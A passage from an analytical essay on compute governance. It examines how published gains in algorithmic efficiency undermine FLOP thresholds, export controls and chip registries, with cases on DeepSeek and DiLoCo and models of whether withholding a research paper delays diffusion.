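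A threshold of 10^26 would still catch the leading developers in this example, because they get the same improvements and would probably keep spending. But a developer could now stay below the threshold and still train a model with the ability legislators had in mind when they chose the number. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and warns that training could eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

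### Is threefold a year right?

The tripling comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024), which compared 231 language models. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8× efficiency gain per year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× per year. The estimate covers only the main pretraining stage of models up to 2023, so it is best treated as a historical rate.

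Newer estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates about 6×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6× when the training data and model size stay fixed. In a 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table applies each rate to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

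| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | FLOP needed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 paper | 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's 2026 best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^18 |

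The last entry is hard to believe, because it would mean reproducing a frontier model's abilities with about 1/8,000 of the computation that even the weak INTELLECT-1 took. Even 10× a year gives strange results over long periods. Ho points out that it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose algorithms don't look that different.

The disagreement is partly about whether to count gains from better data. A developer catching up with an older model can use better data, including data generated by a stronger model. MIRI's method includes the resulting gains in its measure of efficiency, while Gundlach's excludes them by design. The broader measure is the relevant one for a regulator, because a compute threshold fails just as badly when better data reduces the compute needed. But a rate measured over one year of catching up is a poor guide to the next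 four.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The single multiplier A may also be the wrong tool. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the tripling estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the improvements in a small modern model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than 2×. Together they gave a 7.9× gain over an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×. Adding published estimates for sparse experts, data and the way models divide up text brought the total to about 76×.

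They then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a fairly high prediction error and 29× at a lower one that took more computation to reach. This can happen if error falls at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the error is aC^(−α) with the old method and bC^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two equal gives the factor by which the new method reduces the computation:

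saving = (a ÷ b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

where C is what the old method would have needed. If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with C.

Extending the measured curves to 2023 training budgets gives a gain of 352× from the switch to Transformers. Dividing computation better between model size and amount of text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360×, still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000×. In logarithmic terms, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

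The weak point is extrapolating to frontier budgets from experiments whose largest models had 29 million weights, a leap Ho describes as heroic. In 2024, his own team looked for changes in the scaling exponents and found them negligible. He now thinks scale dependence explains an important share of the gains, though he doesn't consider the question settled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats the single multiplier as conclusively refuted.

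If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the threshold example is wrong to assume steady tripling. A threshold set in 2026 starts from that year's models, which already use Transformers and the better balance of size and text. Progress appears to continue every year when measured against an LSTM, but only because budgets grow. Switching from a current dense model to sparse experts gives a single gain of about 2×. A threshold might therefore work well for years and then fail suddenly when somebody invents a better design.

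The main reason to doubt this reassuring version is the data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training computation, so larger computing budgets can't explain the gain. Ho estimates that it amounts to a 2× to 5× improvement in efficiency a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, across the industry, the top models improved mainly because their training computation rose nearly 5,000-fold, while better methods mattered much more for small, efficient models. A compute threshold is therefore good at catching the leaders, who still get ahead by using more computation, but it is likely to miss the small models that follow them.

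### DeepSeek and the export controls

DeepSeek is the usual example of efficiency research defeating a control, and its papers are unusually detailed. It trained V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek priced the run at $5.6 million, and many people took this as the cost of catching up with American companies. But DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The policy analyst Gregory Allen made the same point to a House committee and called the comparison with American companies' total spending unfair.

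The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with the US export controls of 2022. Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. This is a serious handicap for a sparse expert model, which has to send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and communication would have taken about as long as computation.

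To cope with slow links between chips, DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that data for one batch travelled while the chips calculated another. They limited the router to sending each word-piece to at most four machines, and sent the data to the experts in 8 bits, which halved that traffic. They also avoided a common way of splitting single calculations between chips, because it depends on fast links. As a result, communication added almost nothing to the training time. The compressed cache and the sparse experts, by contrast, save memory and computation on any chip and would have been worth having without export controls.

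Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to make better use of limited computing. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called this view flawed because American companies also work constantly on efficiency without a shortage to force them, and a shortage holds a company back even as it encourages efficiency. RAND expected the controls to constrain China more over time, but not to block its progress completely.

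Later events mostly favour RAND. DeepSeek increased its training compute despite its efficiency savings. V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion word-pieces, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. DeepSeek still placed it three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The company also seems to have moved to better chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) found numerical traces in the published weights that match older Nvidia chips for V3 and newer, export-restricted ones for V4. The traces don't show where those chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, or whether anyone broke the rules.

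Other Chinese developers regard chips as the bottleneck. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would expect a smaller delay if it could replace the lost computing with better algorithms.

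Brookings may still prove right over a longer period. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) think the restrictions hurt now but give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has told investors that training on domestic chips is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that engineers have already used Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model, although Chinese chips still struggle with training. Efficiency research helps with the move to domestic chips. DeepSeek's methods for hiding communication delays now work on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and it has published the code for Nvidia's. A limit on link speed led to techniques that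 reduce the need for fast links, and any developer can read about them.

Whether V4-Pro exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP also depends on how its compute is counted. The rule of six gives 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold, but it leaves out some operations, mostly in attention. For V3, the fuller count by Zhao and colleagues is about 13% higher than the rule gives. A similar correction would put V4-Pro over the threshold, even before adding the reinforcement learning that came afterwards.

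### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it generally does better if it can write more. This moves some of the computation needed for a given level of performance from training to inference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a quarter of V4-Pro's total. When it can write more, it does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, though it knows fewer facts and does worse on the hardest tasks that require a model to act on its own. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining computation.

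A training threshold doesn't count the computation people use later to run the model. This is less serious for large services, which have to pay for extra computation on every question and are easy to find anyway. Someone who needs only a few very good answers can afford the extra computation and would not stand out.

Distillation leaves a different gap, because the student's FLOP count doesn't include the teacher's. A student trained with 3% of its teacher's compute, as DistilBERT was, would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the teacher took 10^26, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio for a frontier model could be quite different. Distillation also doesn't take a developer beyond the abilities of the best available teacher, so the threshold can still catch the first developer to reach a new ability, though it misses those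 who copy it.

The owner of a teacher model can make it harder to copy through distillation. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation have slowed Chinese developers and are part of the reason the Chinese company Z.AI has not released its next flagship model on schedule. These defences apply to a model's outputs, so they don't require anyone to count FLOP. They fail once a sufficiently strong model has open weights, because anyone with enough chips to run the model can then generate as much training data from it as they like.

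## Who gains when computing goes further, newcomers or the leaders?

A cheaper way to train models lets a small company do what the leaders did last year, and it lets the leaders do something new. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first result the access effect, in which more actors can reach a given ability as its cost falls. It calls the second the performance effect, in which each actor reaches a greater ability for the same spending.

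Their model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b = f_h(i) operations at current chip prices. Those operations produce performance p = f_a(b) with current algorithms, so

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance and increase the performance a given budget can buy. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

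### Two developers and a tenfold gain

Suppose a large developer can afford 10^26 FLOP and a small one can afford 10^24, a hundredth as much. Then somebody publishes methods that make training ten times as efficient. The table shows each developer's effective compute and its model's failure rate on a fixed task. The 20% starting rate is invented. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training computation, and the other rates follow from that estimate.

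| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute before the gain | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Effective compute after the gain | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Failure rate before the gain | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate after the gain | 14% | 7% |

Now suppose that some ability appears at an effective compute of 10^25. Only the large developer has it before the efficiency gain, and both have it afterwards. By then the large developer has reached 10^27, which nobody had reached before, and will be the first to find any new abilities that appear there. The small developer needs a hundredfold gain in total to reach the large one's starting point, which would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year, or two years if it rose tenfold each year.

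Large investors tend to reach new abilities first because an efficiency gain that everyone shares multiplies the computing each budget can buy by the same factor, leaving the ranking of developers unchanged. This relies on three assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax: budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and developers use only models they have trained themselves.

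Leading developers' budgets have grown fastest, which widens their lead. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

Publishing a method gives everyone roughly equal access to the improvement at once. If a leading company keeps the method to itself, it gets the performance effect and its rivals get nothing until the method leaks, somebody else discovers it, or an employee changes jobs. So when a researcher outside the leading companies publishes, the leaders may keep their relative advantage while many more people gain access to last year's abilities.

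The gain may also depend on the size of the budget. In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to methods that work better at large scale. They estimate that ten years of better algorithms might give only about a 20× gain to someone training with 10^16 FLOP, while cheaper chips gave about 32× over a similar period. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large budgets because budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. If computing became scarce for a long time, they might find more methods that suit small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Efficiency work aimed at small budgets would then help newcomers more than the historical pattern implies.

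The access effect has been large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the computation major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold in about two years.

### A lead does not contain a fixed danger

Pilz and colleagues conclude that if the most capable models pose the worst risks, a government can address those risks, "at least for a time", by overseeing the few companies with the largest budgets. Published efficiency gains don't make these companies harder to find, so the argument supports controls that follow the frontier as it moves.

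A large developer's continued lead is much less reassuring when an ability is dangerous at a fixed level. If the ability at 10^25 FLOP in the example were helping a novice make a biological weapon, it would hardly matter that the large developer's model had since improved. Some dangerous abilities may not appear first in the largest investors' models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training computation, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone design a weapon.

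How much a lead matters depends on how one measures it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that returns to computation diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will eventually almost catch up. All three then worked with Fogelson on a more general version. Let the small developer's effective compute grow by a factor a each year and the large one's by a larger factor b, both from C₀. A performance measure P is "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes:

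P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up near the limit and the gap between them closes. If P rises with log C, the gap is t × log(b ÷ a), which grows without limit. The boundary between these cases is a measure that rises with log log C, for which the gap settles at a constant.

The same models can therefore appear to converge or diverge, depending on the measure. In the table, the gap in failure rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, but the large developer still fails half as often. In chess, the strongest programs continue to improve against each other, but the extra strength is worthless against humans because a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

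For abilities of this kind, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls on computing power only delay a rival. Other dangerous abilities have no obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast it adapts to a defender, and the leaders may keep a useful edge in those. The conclusion also concerns the long run, and a gap that eventually closes can widen for years first.

### Using the head start

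Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period for building defences, after a leader discovers a dangerous ability and before it spreads to malicious actors. The length of this period now depends heavily on open-weight models, because people who can download a model don't have to train one.

The best measurements of how far open models trail closed ones concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that a newer model trailed by six to seven months on a different index in October 2026. For overall ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How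 far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones, so public scores may understate the lag. None of these figures isolates the effect of published methods, since money and distillation also help developers catch up.

Defenders can find many software flaws in a few months. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the following month they had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. In a blog post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to judge its data. Attackers can still exploit a flaw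 that defenders have found but not fixed, so the head start has to be long enough for fixing flaws as well as finding them. Publishing a fix can even help attackers if users have to wait for it. Epoch AI reports that an open-weight model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks such defences can be reused millions of times. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This objection is strong for organisations that update slowly, but weaker for a browser maker that can update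 most of its users' software automatically.

Leaders would find it harder to defend against biological threats. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a highly capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Leaders could make better use of their head start by controlling physical inputs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works the same way however cheap the model was. They also have less of an advantage when performance is near a ceiling, although they can still run more copies of their models than an attacker can. If the danger is a model that nobody can control, a more capable version of it offers little defence.

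### Does cheaper computing make developers safer?

Developers could spend some of their savings on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that it does not cause a disaster are s, and a disaster harms every developer. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to computation, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

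Multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending improves the odds of safety by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5. The odds improve only if α is greater than θβ, which means that safety work has to scale better with spending than performance does, after allowing for the extra danger that performance brings. Jensen and colleagues worked out what competing developers would choose and found that cheaper computing raises safety only under the same condition.

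Nobody knows which side of the line AI is on. Jensen and colleagues mention one study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as models grew, so the favourable case is possible. Their result also assumes identical developers who know each other's positions, a single input and a prize of fixed size. They checked it by computer at many settings but did not prove it.

The model's most important omission for efficiency research is the entry of new developers. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, one developer creates a 1% risk and ten create a 9.6% risk. The access effect could therefore raise the total risk even if each existing developer became safer. Many efficiency papers also differ from a price cut because they improve performance without making safety work cheaper. In the equations, this increases B, which lowers s when θ is above zero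 unless developers respond by spending more on safety.

Secrecy has its own problems in models like this. The plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that safety can be especially poor when one developer has a small lead, because those behind may cut corners to catch up, and that an overwhelming lead is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if their capabilities are hidden. The summary advises that changing the price of computing is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

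### How the rules can adapt

Governments can revise thresholds, but proposals differ on whether to raise or lower them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that should rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, recommends lowering thresholds as algorithms improve. A rising threshold suits duties meant for the leaders, while a falling one suits an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes. After the tenfold gain in the example, the falling threshold would also have to cover the small developer and everyone with a similar budget, and it becomes more expensive to enforce each time it is lowered.

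**Chip registries** avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on what anyone trains. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with definitions that governments would monitor and renegotiate. They accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but expect governments to be able to control the strongest models anyway. That is reasonable for the strongest models, but as efficiency improves, the same dangerous capability takes less computing power. After a hundredfold gain, 100 unregistered chips can do what once took 10,000.

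New chips are much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. Barnett therefore wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, build location tracking into new chips, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

The definition of a cluster could include **memory as well as speed**. The US registration rule that lapsed in 2025 measured only speed. But even slow chips must hold a model's weights while they train it, so limiting the memory of unregistered clusters would restrict the size of the models people could train on them. Barnett suggests this as one response to distributed training. Compression research would reduce the memory a model needs, so officials would have to revise the memory limit too.

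**Inspections and whistleblower protection** rely more on people than on technical limits. Barnett proposes interviews with researchers, legal protection for employees who report violations, and inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as at American nuclear plants. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors test random samples of finished chips for tampering. Testing one chip in a thousand would give them a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips. States may refuse access to military sites, which would seriously limit any international version, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

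*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI paper, finds that rules based only on cluster size leave a gap for distributed training, but that chip tracking and conventional enforcement could largely close it.

### Which levers survive published efficiency gains

A fixed FLOP threshold meant to stop a particular dangerous ability is the easiest measure to undermine. Registration by cluster speed and customer checks at separate cloud companies are nearly as easy to undermine, because a developer can split a training run across clusters or companies. Restrictions on finished models lose most of their effect once a comparable open-weight model is cheap to run.

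Export controls hold up better against efficiency gains. They can preserve a lead where more computation continues to bring more ability. But if a danger arises at a fixed level of ability, they mainly delay others from reaching that level, and published efficiency methods shorten the delay.

Oversight of the largest developers can withstand efficiency gains as long as reaching the frontier takes a huge budget. Chip-factory monitoring and chip registries can too, because a better training algorithm doesn't make advanced chips easier to manufacture. However, governments can tolerate fewer missing chips as algorithms improve. Inspections, whistleblower protection and controls on physical inputs such as synthetic DNA depend least on how much computation a model needs.

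The order in which governments build these levers matters because some losses are hard to undo. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. A chip registry that starts after the chips have spread will be incomplete, and by then published methods will have made each missing chip more useful.

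## How much difference does withholding one paper make?

The counterfactual impact of a paper is the difference between what happens if it appears and what would have happened without it. For a method that others could discover, that difference depends mostly on how long another team would take to publish the same thing, or to find it and use it quietly. If a rival would have posted the method next month, withholding it gives governments one more month to adapt their controls. If nobody else would have found it for five years, governments might have time to pass a law and set up a chip registry.

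### A formula for the delay

Suppose n other teams are working on the problem, each finds the method at an average rate of λ times a year, and a share q of the teams that find it publish. If the teams work independently and the rates stay constant, then

expected years until another team has the method = 1 ÷ (nλ)

expected years until another team publishes it = 1 ÷ (nλq)

The second line also assumes that a new team takes up the problem whenever a team solves it without publishing. The table shows two cases with invented numbers.

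| | Popular problem | Neglected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Other teams (n) | 10 | 2 |
| Average time one team would need (1 ÷ λ) | 20 months | 5 years |
| Share that publish (q) | One half | One half |
| Expected time until another team has the method | 2 months | 2.5 years |
| Expected time until another team publishes it | 4 months | 5 years |

A researcher rarely knows which column applies. If both are equally likely, the expected delay before publication is two years and eight months, but the method has an even chance of being public within about eight months. The neglected case accounts for nearly all of the average. If a year passes without anyone publishing, the chance that the problem is neglected rises from 50% to 94%.

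The formula's least realistic assumption is that the rates are constant. Teams read the same papers and get access to the same tools at about the same time, so discoveries tend to cluster. A team that has just found a method therefore has some evidence that others are close.

### Who has to wait

Withholding a paper may not delay leading laboratories, because they may already have the method or a substitute for it. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) points out that Google was able to train Gemini Ultra across several data centres because its own network between them was so fast. If a laboratory already has a method, an outsider who withholds it only protects the laboratory's lead.

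Developers who learn mainly from papers face the full delay when one is withheld. They include start-ups, universities and any developer that a government wants to restrain, so most of secrecy's benefit for governance comes from slowing this group down. They also learn from a paper that the method works, which saves them from spending money on approaches that don't.

Regulators usually learn of a weakness only when it becomes public. In the neglected case, another team has the method for an average of two and a half years before anyone publishes it, and officials could spend that time relying on a control that no longer works. The US rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres together, which would have been harder to justify if nobody had shown publicly that distant sites can train one model. Withholding a paper therefore gives regulators time to respond only if somebody tells them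 what to do.

### How DiLoCo spread

The techniques that DiLoCo combines were public years before the paper. Douillard and colleagues trace the idea of training copies of a model separately and then averaging them to a 2017 paper about learning on mobile phones. A 2019 paper presented it as a way to reduce communication. In 2020 another team added Nesterov momentum to the averaging step, as DiLoCo does, but tested it with only two copies of a small model that exchanged updates every 20 steps. The next year, a larger study of image classifiers concluded that the approach had problems at scale.

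DiLoCo appeared in November 2023. Five months later, Prime Intellect announced that it had raised $5.5 million and would use methods like it to train large models across scattered clusters. Eight months after DiLoCo appeared, *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) reproduced the main result and released code, including a version only 180 lines long. With eight groups, its small model reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for ordinary training.

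*OpenDiLoCo* also trained a model with 1.1 billion weights across Canada, Finland and the United States. At this size, DiLoCo did noticeably worse than ordinary training when the groups exchanged updates every 500 steps (11.14 against 10.52, where lower is better), and came closer when they did so every 125 steps (10.76). A conference abstract for the paper described the method as "not necessarily" a replacement for ordinary training, because it used computation less efficiently in shorter runs.

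By December 2024, the much larger INTELLECT-1 had followed. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training the model across five countries on three continents, using computing power from 30 independent providers. In May 2025, *INTELLECT-2* reported reinforcement learning on a global network that anyone could join.

Commercial use is harder to date. Prime Intellect was building its business around these methods by spring 2024. In April 2026, Douillard called Google's newest version practical for "production-level" training, but in July *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described it as research. The commercial motive has grown. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on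 networks to connect regions.

### How long would secrecy have lasted?

Within eight months of the method's publication, Jaghouar and colleagues had reproduced it from the paper, down to the settings of the outer optimiser. This is good evidence that followers can turn a paper into working code quickly, but it gives little indication of how long they would have needed without the paper.

The wait may well have been short, because all the main ingredients were public and the companies with the most chips had a strong reason to link their sites. Other teams were working on different solutions. In its April 2024 survey, Prime Intellect described SWARM, which splits a model among unreliable machines with slow connections, and Varuna, a Microsoft method for slower networks inside a single cluster. Epoch AI describes CocktailSGD, which combined quantisation with sparsification to fine-tune models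 of up to 20 billion weights.

On the other hand, three years passed between the 2020 momentum paper and DiLoCo. According to Douillard and colleagues, most earlier work exchanged updates at least every 20 steps. The discouraging 2021 study may have put people off trying longer gaps between exchanges with bigger models. Later methods, including the one behind Covenant-72B, also built on DiLoCo, so withholding it might have delayed them too.

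One discovery in three years suggests a rate of about 0.3 a year, but the rate was probably higher by 2024, when far more people were working on language models than in 2020. If Google had kept DiLoCo secret, six months to two years seems a reasonable guess for the delay, though nobody can test it. The delay would have affected start-ups and academics, but not Google, which already had the method, or approaches such as SWARM that don't depend on DiLoCo.

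### Would somebody else have done it anyway?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has had to answer this question about his own work. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He saw it as a first step towards harder safety problems, but it also made chatbots more useful and profitable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argues that the work was "increasingly overdetermined" because its growing commercial value gave many other people a reason to do it, and one of them would have. He adds that safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed AI up, so their accidental contributions are a small part of total progress. He guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

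Only part of this argument applies to efficiency research. Cheaper training saves money for everyone who trains models, so others would probably do much of this work anyway. But the whole purpose of an efficiency paper is to make AI cheaper, so that contribution is hardly accidental.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) replies that attention in research is scarcer than Christiano assumes. Few people work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher could go unused for years. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning, which a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about a few years before it became common knowledge. It also warns that small early gains compound, and that many researchers who each excuse a small acceleration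 will together cause a large one.

The point about scarce attention is a good one, and the gap before DiLoCo supports it. The point about compounding is weaker. A commenter objected that if progress is exponential, a discovery saves only the time that the rest of the field would have needed to make the same amount of progress. Suppose ability grows as C₀e^(kt) and a discovery multiplies it by m. Then

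m × C₀e^(kt) = C₀e^(k(t + ln m ÷ k))

so every later milestone arrives ln m ÷ k years sooner, and this lead never grows. If efficiency triples each year, k is ln 3. A method that makes training 10% more efficient then brings later milestones forward by about a month, and one that doubles efficiency brings them forward by seven and a half months. Once somebody else finds the method, even that lead disappears, apart from whatever people achieved with it in the meantime. Early gains would matter more if progress were faster than exponential, which could happen if AI systems take over more of the research.

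Even people who agree on this way of counting can reach different numbers. In the comments on Christiano's post, a critic argued that ChatGPT owed its success mainly to RLHF and had brought about $10 billion in extra AI investment. The critic thought this had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. The reply's estimate for the effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks.

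Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have had no net effect. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". This applies to a paper's benefits as well as its harms, so an author who excuses the harm because a rival would have published the same work a month later can claim only a month's worth of the benefit.

### Ten teams with the same method

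The other teams also have to decide whether to publish, and the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse: an act happens too often when any one of many well-meaning people can take it alone. Suppose N teams have a method whose publication would do more harm than good, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

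1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten teams, none of them selfish or careless, each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The figure depends on the teams making mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same arguments, they may be right or wrong together, and if they always were, the chance would fall back to 10%.

The curse also limits what one team can achieve alone. If a team decides not to publish after all, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will, so holding back keeps the method secret only 39% of the time. The group can gain much more from a common decision than any one team can from holding back alone.

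Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for teams to reach something like a common decision. One is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is awkward when the information itself is dangerous, and a team may not know who else has the method.

A team can also correct for its own optimism without consulting anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a team can ask what publication would be worth if every other team had decided against it. In one worked example, where teams' estimates are typically off by 1, a team should publish only if it estimates the net benefit at more than 0.54 when there are two teams, and more than 1 when there are four.

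The remaining option is to defer to the group while still disagreeing with it. The teams could follow a law or a journal's screening rule, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could publish only if it believes that most of the others would approve. In simulations with five teams, majority voting did almost as well as knowing the true value. Deferring to a group has worked in practice at least once. American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, and the pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year.

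A vote among efficiency researchers would be biased toward publishing. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think a project is harmful may never acquire the skills to carry it out, so they would have no vote. Giving every participant a veto would create the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic person would decide and too many useful papers would stay unpublished.

The main objection to all of this comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as evidence against their principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so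 a push towards acting alone did some good. Modern science rewards whoever publishes first, so excessive deference is a much smaller worry in machine learning. A team that waits can also still publish later, but it can't take the method back once it has published.

### If AI systems find the methods

AI systems that search for algorithms could shorten all of these delays. In the formula, a tool that makes every team ten times as fast multiplies λ by ten, which cuts the five-year wait for a neglected method to six months.

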